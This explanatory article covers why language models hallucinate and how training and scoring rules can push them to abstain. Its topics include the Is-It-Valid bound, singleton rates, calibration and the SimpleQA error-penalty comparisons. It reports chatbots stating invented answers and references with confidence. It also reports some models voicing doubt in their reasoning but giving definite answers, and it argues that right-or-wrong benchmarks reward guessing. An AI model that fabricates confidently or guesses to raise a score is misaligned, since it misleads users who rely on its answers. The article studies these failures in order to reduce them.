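# From predicting text to answering reliably: how language models are trained and tested to avoid fabrication and to abstain

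## What prediction and reliable answering each ask of a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers first train to predict the next word in a vast body of text and then train to follow instructions and answer questions. These assistants sometimes produce false statements fluently and with no sign of doubt. Remedies include letting the model search for facts, and training and testing it to answer when it is likely to be right and otherwise respond with "I don't know".

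The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked for context.

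Researchers call such a reply a hallucination: a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's short explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) at one point omits the last condition, defining hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word for confident errors and count a suitably hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis. The Nature article avoids the dispute by analysing an abstract set of errors and leaving borderline cases aside.

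An abstention is a response that gives no answer because the model is unsure, such as "I don't know" or a request for missing context. Studies also differ in what they count as an abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes refusals of harmful requests, which are not about uncertainty, and treats "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as a partial abstention. The same response may therefore count as an abstention in one study and an answer in another, which makes abstention rates from different papers hard to compare.

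### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". A next-token predictor therefore also defines a probability distribution over entire documents, and it can generate them by sampling. The software draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

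Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model to assign higher probability to real text. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(x) over texts x from the training distribution, which is expressed in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss on a text is 0 nats if the model assigns it probability 1, 0.69 nats at probability 1/2, 6.9 nats at 1/1000, and infinite at 0. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the text that occurred, not on whether the text is true. The data does not provide that information in usable form either, since, as OpenAI points out, pretraining text is not labeled true or false.

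A model with only this training is a base model. Given a question, it continues with plausible text, which may be an answer or more questions, as in a quiz. All later training is called post-training, and *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical order. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts with good responses, so that it learns to follow instructions. Preference training shifts it towards responses that people prefer when comparing several. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In recent pipelines, the score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

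### The unknown birthday

Suppose a new document states the birthday of a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training data. If we ignore leap years and assume births are spread evenly over the year, a model has no reason to prefer one date to another, so the best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365. The loss on the date is then ln 365, or about 5.9 nats, whichever date the document contains. Any other distribution has a higher average loss, because lowering the probability of some dates increases their loss by more in total than raising the probability of others reduces theirs.

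This forecast, which gives all 365 dates equal probability, is the best possible, but it is a very poor source of answers. A date sampled from it is wrong 364 times in 365, and choosing the most probable date doesn't help, because they all tie.

A model that puts 99.9% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over the 365 dates will almost never state a false birthday. But when the document does give a date, the model has assigned that date a probability of only 1 in 365,000. Its loss is then 12.8 nats, more than double the loss of a model that spreads all its probability evenly over the dates. If it put all its probability on "I don't know", the loss would be infinite. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint behind the Nature article, makes the same point about any model that always outputs "I don't know": it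 avoids errors but fails at density estimation, which means matching the distribution of the data.

Putting more admissions of ignorance into the training text would not fix this. Suppose that of every ten passages where a birthday could appear, one says the date is unknown and nine state it. The best predictor then gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% among the dates, so a sampled response is still false about 90% of the time. The predictor has learned how often writers abstain, and writers mostly abstain when they themselves lack a fact. The author of an obituary knows the date, so the frequency of "I don't know" in the training text does not track which facts the model lacks.

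Kalai and Vempala (2024) write in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that "prediction and generation have different desiderata". They give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named café last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard works well if it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", but a system that composes whole sentences of this kind will nearly always describe an event that never happened. They add that a model is unlikely to stop partway through and write "actually never mind, I have no idea", because the training text does not contain such retractions. They then prove lower bounds on how often a good predictor must err.

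In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues tried the birthday case on DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, asking for Kalai's own birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They used DeepSeek's chat app, which runs a post-trained version of the model, so pretraining can't fully explain the errors. In their preprint, they attribute much of the rest to tests that penalize a wrong answer no more than an abstention.

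### Calibration and discrimination

A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over birthdays is calibrated, which is a virtue but is easy to confuse with reliability. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The birthday predictor is perfectly calibrated because a date given a probability of 1/365 is right once in 365 cases, yet almost every birthday it generated would be false.

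Pretraining should also be expected to produce calibrated models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where it puts 70% of its probability on one answer. Lowering that 70% a little would reduce the loss, and training that minimises cross-entropy should find such a simple improvement. The full argument is partly conjecture, since only one of its three steps has a complete proof and the other two have proofs of weaker claims, but the experiments fit it. The researchers sampled many responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.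 Post-trained versions and base models that wrote out their reasoning first were not reliably calibrated.

Post-training need not restore all of the base model's calibration. The term has two meanings here. The first is the match between a model's probabilities and the distribution of text. A model that answers reliably has to give up some of this match, and the Nature article argues that aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense because they should not hallucinate. The second is the match between a model's confidence in its own answer and the chance that the answer is right, which is worth keeping.

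Calibration alone is not enough for reliable answering. A model also needs discrimination, which is how well its confidence signal separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help choose which answers to withhold.

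A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. In a simulation with good calibration and an AUROC of 0.71, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The simulation used synthetic data built to resemble published calibration curves, so the 52% figure illustrates the size of the problem but doesn't measure any one model.

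### Four reasons to abstain

In the birthday example, the model lacks a fact that somebody knows. A larger model or one with a search engine might supply the date, so whether to abstain depends on which model is answering. In three other situations, any model should abstain, however much it has learned.

Some questions have answers that nobody knows, such as those about unsolved problems and future events, and adding detail to the question would not help. Others rest on a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues use the example of whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, to which a good response is that leopards have no wings. Others are underspecified. If a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give, nobody can answer without the dog's weight, so it is more useful to ask for the weight than to say only "I don't know".

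Other classifications are finer. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, uses six groups. It separates questions with missing context from questions with unclear intent, and adds subjective questions and stale questions, whose answers changed after the model's training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests on the same groups. Stale questions resemble the case of the missing fact. Subjective questions fit none of the four reasons well, and Kirichenko and colleagues call their AbstentionBench groups neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

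The distinction matters because models do well on some of these and badly on others. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. For models from 2024 and early 2025, recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers and close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. In one open series of models, supervised fine-tuning raised recall on most kinds of question but sharply lowered it where context was missing, possibly because the fine-tuning data contained few such prompts.

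Confidence alone is also unlikely to cover all four. Wen and colleagues treat a question's answerability and the model's confidence in its response as separate grounds for abstaining. When Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the context from mathematics problems, models trained for step-by-step reasoning often invented the missing figures and solved the resulting problem. A model that invented the same figures on every attempt would look confident by any measure based on repeated sampling. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) builds on such failures and proposes treating every failure to abstain, including those involving missing facts, as an answer to a question the user did not ask.

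### What reliability adds

To predict text, a language model only has to assign probabilities well across the possible continuations. A model that answers people has to commit to one response, so it needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a threshold for giving that answer. The threshold depends on how serious an error would be. When the estimate falls below it, the model has to abstain, even where ordinary text would continue with a specific answer, such as a date.

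For the unknown birthday, the model's predictions already contain much of what it needs. It gives no date more than 1/365 of the probability, and such an even spread is a sign that it doesn't know the answer. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training data, so the model concentrates the probability on one date, and replying "I don't know" would withhold a correct answer. This failure is called over-abstention, and it is why a model that always abstains is no solution. Kalai and colleagues observe that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Avoiding false statements is harder for a general assistant, which has to handle a much wider range of questions.

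A model that notices a problem with a question does not necessarily act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that some models expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) used underspecified questions to measure separately how often models noticed that information was missing and how often they abstained. Plain reinforcement learning raised both rates, but a clear gap between them remained after training.

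## Which errors prediction alone produces

Even a base model trained on flawless text would make mistakes. It would seldom misspell a common word but would often invent a birthday. Kalai and colleagues explain this difference by comparing two tasks: writing a valid statement, and classifying a given statement as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for the second task, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rate at which it misclassifies statements sets a minimum for the rate of errors in the text it writes.

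### The Is-It-Valid reduction

The argument starts from a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. Each text is either valid (in the set V) or an error (in the set E). A valid text might give a person's real birthday or the answer "I don't know", while an error might give one of the 364 wrong dates. The training text contains no errors and follows a distribution p, so p(E) = 0. The base model is a distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is p̂(E), the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error.

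The judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, presents texts one at a time. Half of them come from p and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model labels a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. The share of texts that it labels wrongly is err_iiv. For any base model,

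err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in real text.

The proof compares the model's misjudgements with the errors it would generate, treating texts above and below the threshold separately.

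1. Above the threshold, the model's misjudgements are errors that it labels valid. Each such text turns up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Here the model therefore generates errors at least twice as often as it misjudges texts.
2. Below the threshold, its misjudgements are valid texts that it labels errors. The test draws on real text only half the time, so doubling the rate of these misjudgements gives the full probability that real text falls below the threshold.
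3. The model's own probability of generating a text below the threshold differs from that figure by at most δ. Valid texts can account for only a little of it, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Everything beyond |V|/|E| must fall on errors.
4. Adding the results for the two sides gives the bound.

Unknown birthdays can be used to check the bound. Take M people, all equally likely to come up, whose birthdays don't appear in the training data. There are M true statements about their birthdays and 364M false ones. The best predictor gives each statement a probability of 1/(365M), just under the threshold of 1/(364M), so it labels every statement an error and mislabels the valid half of the test examples. That makes err_iiv equal to 1/2. No text lies above the threshold, so δ is 0 and the bound is 1 − 1/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365,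 which differs from the bound by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Spelling is the opposite case, because a model that has read a great deal of English easily tells "Greetings" from "Greatings". Its err_iiv is therefore close to zero, and the lower bound doesn't imply any spelling errors.

A second version of the theorem covers questions and answers. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is 2/364.

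### Why training keeps δ small

A model with a large δ escapes the bound, so the argument needs a reason to expect a small one after pretraining. Suppose a model generates texts from T 80% of the time, but they make up only 70% of real text. Then δ is 0.1. Now multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss becomes

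loss(s) = loss(1) − p(T) × ln s + ln(1 − p̂(T) + s × p̂(T))

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If the slope is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss. In the example, setting s to about 0.58 reduces the share of T to 70% and lowers the loss by about 0.028 nats per text. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

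This is a weak form of calibration. It concerns a single threshold, and a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability meets it perfectly. Because the condition is so weak, the theorem can apply even to a base model that fails stricter tests of calibration. Anyone with access to the probabilities can estimate δ by counting how many training and generated texts lie above the threshold. Experiments have found base models calibrated in related senses.

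### Facts that appear once

Calculating the bound for birthdays requires an estimate of how many birthdays the training data lacks. Suppose the data contains ten birthday notices. Four concern one celebrity, three concern another, and the remaining three concern people who appear once each. Those last three are singletons, so the singleton rate, sr, is 30%. Alan Turing devised an estimator that takes this share as the chance that the next notice will concern somebody new. The intuition is that a person who appeared only once could easily not have appeared at all, so the number of singletons indicates how many other people the sample just missed. The errors come from the birthdays missing from the data, since a model may well memorise the singletons themselves.

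Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, any algorithm that learns from N training examples about such arbitrary facts satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question. A singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person give these results:

| | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
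| Subtract 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 11.8% | 1.5% |
| Guaranteed error, before subtracting δ | 7.7% | 18.0% |

The paper's statement that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts leaves out the formula's correction terms. With fewer than about 330,000 training examples, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing. This doesn't mean that small training sets are safer. The term that depends on N, the number of examples, allows for an unrepresentative sample. It shrinks as N grows because the singleton rate becomes a more precise estimate of how much is missing from the training data.

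Kalai and colleagues give the proof in a supplement. Training cannot depend on the birthdays of people whose birthdays are missing from the data, so the proof treats those dates as if they were drawn at random after training. The model's labels for the 365 dates are then unrelated to the date drawn, and on average it misjudges half of the test items about these people. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least about as large as the probability of meeting a fact that is missing from the training data. The singleton rate estimates this probability.

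The supplement also describes a learner that does about as well as a calibrated model can. It memorises every date in the data. For people whose dates are missing, it abstains as often as real text does and otherwise guesses every date with equal probability. This learner has a δ of 0, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most 20.1%. Calibration therefore forces about as many errors as there are missing facts.

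### What the theorems assume

Most of the simplifications favor the model. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions in use follow the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where any of these assumptions fails.

The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other, so nothing in the data helps a model infer a missing one. Real facts are often related, and a model that learns those relationships can make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound, which did not cover prompts or abstentions. They discuss statements about who ate what, where and when. If many people ate the same lunch in the same place every day, a model could learn their habits and would hallucinate less about them. The earlier theorem therefore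 requires that no unobserved fact be much more likely than the others.

The bound is also useful only when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain.

The 20% singleton rate is an illustration. Developers remove duplicates from their training data, which makes it harder to count how often a fact appears. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. If facts behave the same way, a larger training set will contain more facts without lowering the singleton rate.

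Finally, err is an average over texts sampled with the model's original probabilities. It does not show which questions the model will fail on, or how many errors will remain after post-training changes those probabilities.

### Errors with other causes

Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is practically zero, and so is the minimum error rate that the theorem sets for them. Language models rarely get them wrong. The same reasoning covers facts that follow rules. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to err on whether 572 is less than 120,523, because it can learn the rule from other examples. However, the theorem sets only a minimum, and language models do make mistakes on facts for which that minimum is zero.

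Invented references are the best-known example. Chatbots have long produced them, even though few references should be singletons, apart from those published in the last few days. Authors want readers to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and they dated the dissertation 2002, 2005 and 2007. The correct year was 2001.

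When a model gets references wrong, the likely cause is that it cannot represent the facts well or has not fitted them well. A neural network has to store article titles in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, so it can run short of capacity even if it has far more parameters than there are articles. Kalai and Vempala conclude that looking references up in a database would help even if the database contained only what was in the training data. Such a database would not help with a birthday missing from the training data.

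The Is-It-Valid bound also covers poor models. If even the best classifier that a family of models can provide misjudges many texts, every model in the family must generate errors. For example, trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. If a trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", it has to treat the two openings alike because both end in "out of". It will choose the wrong ending at least half the time, however often both sentences appear in its training data.

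Counting letters shows the same problem in modern models. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did no better. These models process the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, DeepSeek-V3 lacked a suitable method rather than the necessary information.

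Models repeat some errors simply because their training data contain them, which takes no theorem to explain. A good predictor of text that contains conspiracy theories and common misconceptions will reproduce some of them. Post-training reduces these errors, and cleaning the data should help too, but neither adds facts that the data lack, such as a birthday that nobody wrote down. Unusual questions can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead because little in its training resembles the question.

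When a model summarises or translates a document, the facts are in its input, so comparing the output with the source can in principle reveal an invented detail. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that models must make mistakes in these tasks.

### An experimental test

The singleton rate of a real pretraining corpus is hard to vary, so Miao and Kearns built small corpora for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in PNAS in February 2026). They call the singleton rate the "monofact rate" and start from Kalai and Vempala's version of the bound, in which the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration, apart from small corrections.

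Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model then generated 10,000 records of its own. Miao and Kearns varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some training records more often than others. As the monofact rate rose across that range, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

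A rate of 50% where every fact is a singleton does not necessarily violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose together with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns treated the theorem as a guide to which way the quantities should move, and did not check the inequality strictly. They found that the exact relationship varied a good deal between models and datasets.

In the second experiment, they fine-tuned four transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with lower monofact rates learned faster and hallucinated less.

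They then tested whether extra miscalibration would reduce hallucination, as the bound allows. With T5-Small and a monofact rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed near its earlier level, whereas it kept improving slowly in an ordinary training run.

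The 40% figure does not carry over to other architectures. In both GPT-2 models, repeating examples in the first stage reduced hallucination by only 8–10%, and repeating them in the last stage increased it. GPT-2 generates text in the same basic way as today's chat models, so its figure is more relevant, but it comes from models released in 2019 and from highly regular biographies. The check was also not fully independent. PNAS lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which matches the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala. The experiments support the link between rare facts and hallucination but do not show how strong it is in a large model.

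Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by shifting probability towards facts the model has learned well, so that the model makes fewer claims where it cannot distinguish rare truths from plausible falsehoods. They warn that the model may also state the repeated facts too often.

### Validity against breadth

A model can always avoid errors by generating less. At the extreme, it could reproduce only documents from its training data, which are all valid by assumption. In the 20% example, new text would contain a fact outside the training data about one time in five, so this model's δ would be about 0.2. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of roughly zero.

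Theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and co-authors (2025) also studies this trade-off directly. Both treat a language as a set of valid strings, and a generator must produce valid strings after seeing examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise the results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. Researchers call this loss of range "mode collapse".

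A toy case shows the source of the difficulty. Suppose the examples are 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the hidden rule is either "powers of two from 4 upwards" or "multiples of four". A generator that continues with only powers of two, such as 64 and 128, is correct under both rules, but it will never produce 12 or 20 if the rule is "multiples of four". A generator that does produce 12 makes an error if the rule is "powers of two". More powers of two in the training data would not show which rule is correct, because they fit both, and the data contains no examples marked as invalid.

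Full breadth matters less for answering questions than for modelling language. Abstaining is a deliberate loss of breadth, limited to questions the model would probably answer incorrectly.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues, who count Xu and co-authors (2024) among these researchers, reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A model can avoid errors altogether by abstaining, if it gives up calibration to the training text.

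The bound shows how much calibration a model has to give up to avoid errors. Suppose real text always states the date, and 20% of questions are about people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A model that gives the right date for everyone else and responds "I don't know" to that 20% makes no errors. All its responses lie above the threshold, but real text agrees with them only 80% of the time, so δ is 0.2 and cancels the singleton rate. This model differs from real text only on the questions it cannot answer. A model that abstains on every question also makes no errors, but its δ is 1.

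The preprint also cites Xu and co-authors on problems that are too hard to compute, where more training data would not help. For example, no practical program could reliably decrypt a message without the key, but "I don't know" is a valid response to such a request. Limits on computation therefore make hallucination inevitable only if abstentions count as hallucinations; otherwise, they mean that some questions will inevitably go unanswered.

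Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute fabrication to the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. They argue that a transformer models associations among tokens and has no access to the world. Because it must always produce a continuation, it produces something that sounds right where the training data is thin. In their view, a low probability reflects a lack of similar text, and the model cannot use it to recognize that it doesn't know the answer. Rewarding abstention may therefore change how often the model guesses but won't remove the cause.

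The Licensing Oracle is a separate program that checks each answer a model proposes against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. Its developers tested it on two collections of facts, one about US rivers and one about philosophers, and every answer it let through was correct. Without it, the model still gave false answers, even after prompting or fine-tuning had made abstention an option.

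This shows that an external checker can be enough where its database covers the question. It doesn't support Ackermann and Emanuilov's conclusion that nothing else could work. Their system is close to the question-and-answer database that Kalai and colleagues use to argue that hallucination isn't inevitable. It is also doubtful that the transformer is to blame, since the Is-It-Valid bound holds for any model that fits the distribution of text, whatever its architecture. A transformer has to output something, but it can output "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to do this, but they maintain that it will be responding to the surrounding wording rather than to any sign that its answer would be wrong.

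The evidence so far is against the strong form of that last claim. Base models' probabilities match their accuracy fairly well on short answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal activations help predict whether its statements are accurate.

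## What a wrong answer costs compared with no answer

A model that withholds its doubtful answers loses some correct ones along with the wrong ones. How many correct answers it should give up depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a scoring rule can quantify that difference.

### The rule for abstaining

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

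p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

This t is the confidence threshold. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), the odds of being right at the threshold. At 75% confidence, three answers should be right for every wrong one, so the three points gained equal the penalty of 3.

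Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. The best guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better than abstaining on average only if L is below 1/364. If a model assigns a 99.9% probability to its answer for Einstein's birthday, it should give that answer whenever L is below 999.

The rule is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues credit the use of error penalties to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The rule works for any system that can estimate p.

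In a real application, L is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one, both measured against giving no answer. If a correct reply from a customer support bot saves five minutes and a wrong one wastes 45, then L is 9 and the bot should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A bare "I don't know" scores 0, but abstaining may be worth more if the model also asks for a missing detail or directs the user to a better source. If abstaining this way is worth b points, the threshold rises to (b + L)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and b = 0.5, that is 87.5% instead of 75%.

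### Paying for abstentions instead

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of p and abstaining scores t, so the model should again answer only if p is greater than t.

Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts one scheme into the other. With t = 0.75, correct answers, abstentions and errors start with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. Neither step changes which response has the highest expected score. Kalai and colleagues use the reward version in most of their prompts because they find its incentives easier to understand.

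The two schemes can still rank models differently on a test that mixes thresholds. Under the reward scheme, a right answer always scores 1 point more than a wrong one. Under the penalty scheme, the gap is 2 points on a question with a 50% threshold and 10 points on one with a 90% threshold, so the 90% question counts five times as much.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most popular benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 0, and so is the confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

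1. The grader gives every abstention 0 and accepts at least one other response as correct.
2. The model may not know which response that is, but it has a finite list of plausible ones. Since at least one of them is correct, their probabilities of being correct must add up to at least 1.
3. Those probabilities therefore can't all be zero. At least one response has some chance of being correct, which gives it an expected score above 0.
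4. An abstention scores exactly 0, so that response beats it.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or no answer, a model that guesses an unknown birthday will score 1/365 of a point on average, while one that abstains will score zero. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a Model A, which never hallucinates and says when it is unsure, and a Model B, which is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. Model B gets the higher score. If both models knew more, they would differ on fewer questions, but guessing would still raise the average score on those questions.

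The proof does not cover tests in which abstaining is the correct answer. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model has to answer who probably planted the bomb. For many BBQ questions, the correct option is a version of "I don't know", so right-or-wrong grading rewards it. This works only for questions on which every model should abstain, so it can't reward a model that abstains because it lacks a fact that others know.

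Kalai and colleagues also argue that this incentive explains why today's models guess, because developers in effect optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but the proof only identifies the response that scores best and does not show how strongly the scores have shaped any model.

### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, without stating a scoring rule. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. For o4-mini, the figures were 20.6%, 76.8% and 2.6%.

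The table gives each model's score in points per 100 questions, calculated from these percentages.

| Error penalty | Threshold | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0% | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| L = 1 | 50% | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| L = 3 | 75% | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is ordinary accuracy, and o4-mini leads by 4.6 points. The scores are equal when 16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L, so GPT-5-mini leads once the penalty L exceeds 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. o4-mini gave about 200 more right answers than GPT-5-mini and about 2,400 more wrong ones, or roughly twelve extra errors for each extra correct answer. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

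With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both score below a model that never answers. To break even, a model must be right on half of the questions it attempts, but GPT-5-mini was right on 43% and o4-mini on 21%. GPT-5-mini scores above a model that never answers only if the penalty is below about 0.77, and o4-mini only if it is below about 0.27.

Some of GPT-5-mini's answers probably had a much better than even chance of being right. It would have had a positive score if it had given only those, so abstaining on everything would not have been its best option. The negative scores also describe default behavior, since neither model's prompt mentioned a penalty. Models can abstain more or less often when a prompt states the scoring rule.

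### Three ways to calculate an error rate

Published error rates, often under the name "hallucination rate", divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. The same SimpleQA results give very different figures:

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions attempted | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |

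Across all questions, o4-mini gave wrong answers 3.7 times as often as GPT-5-mini. The ratio falls to 1.4 when counting only the questions each model attempted, because GPT-5-mini was also wrong on more than half of its attempts.

Dividing false answers by all questions gives the rate at which a user receives false answers. A model can reduce this rate to zero by never answering. Dividing false answers by attempted questions gives the chance that a given answer is false. This second rate does not account for coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, so a model that answers one question correctly and abstains on the rest has a rate of 0%.

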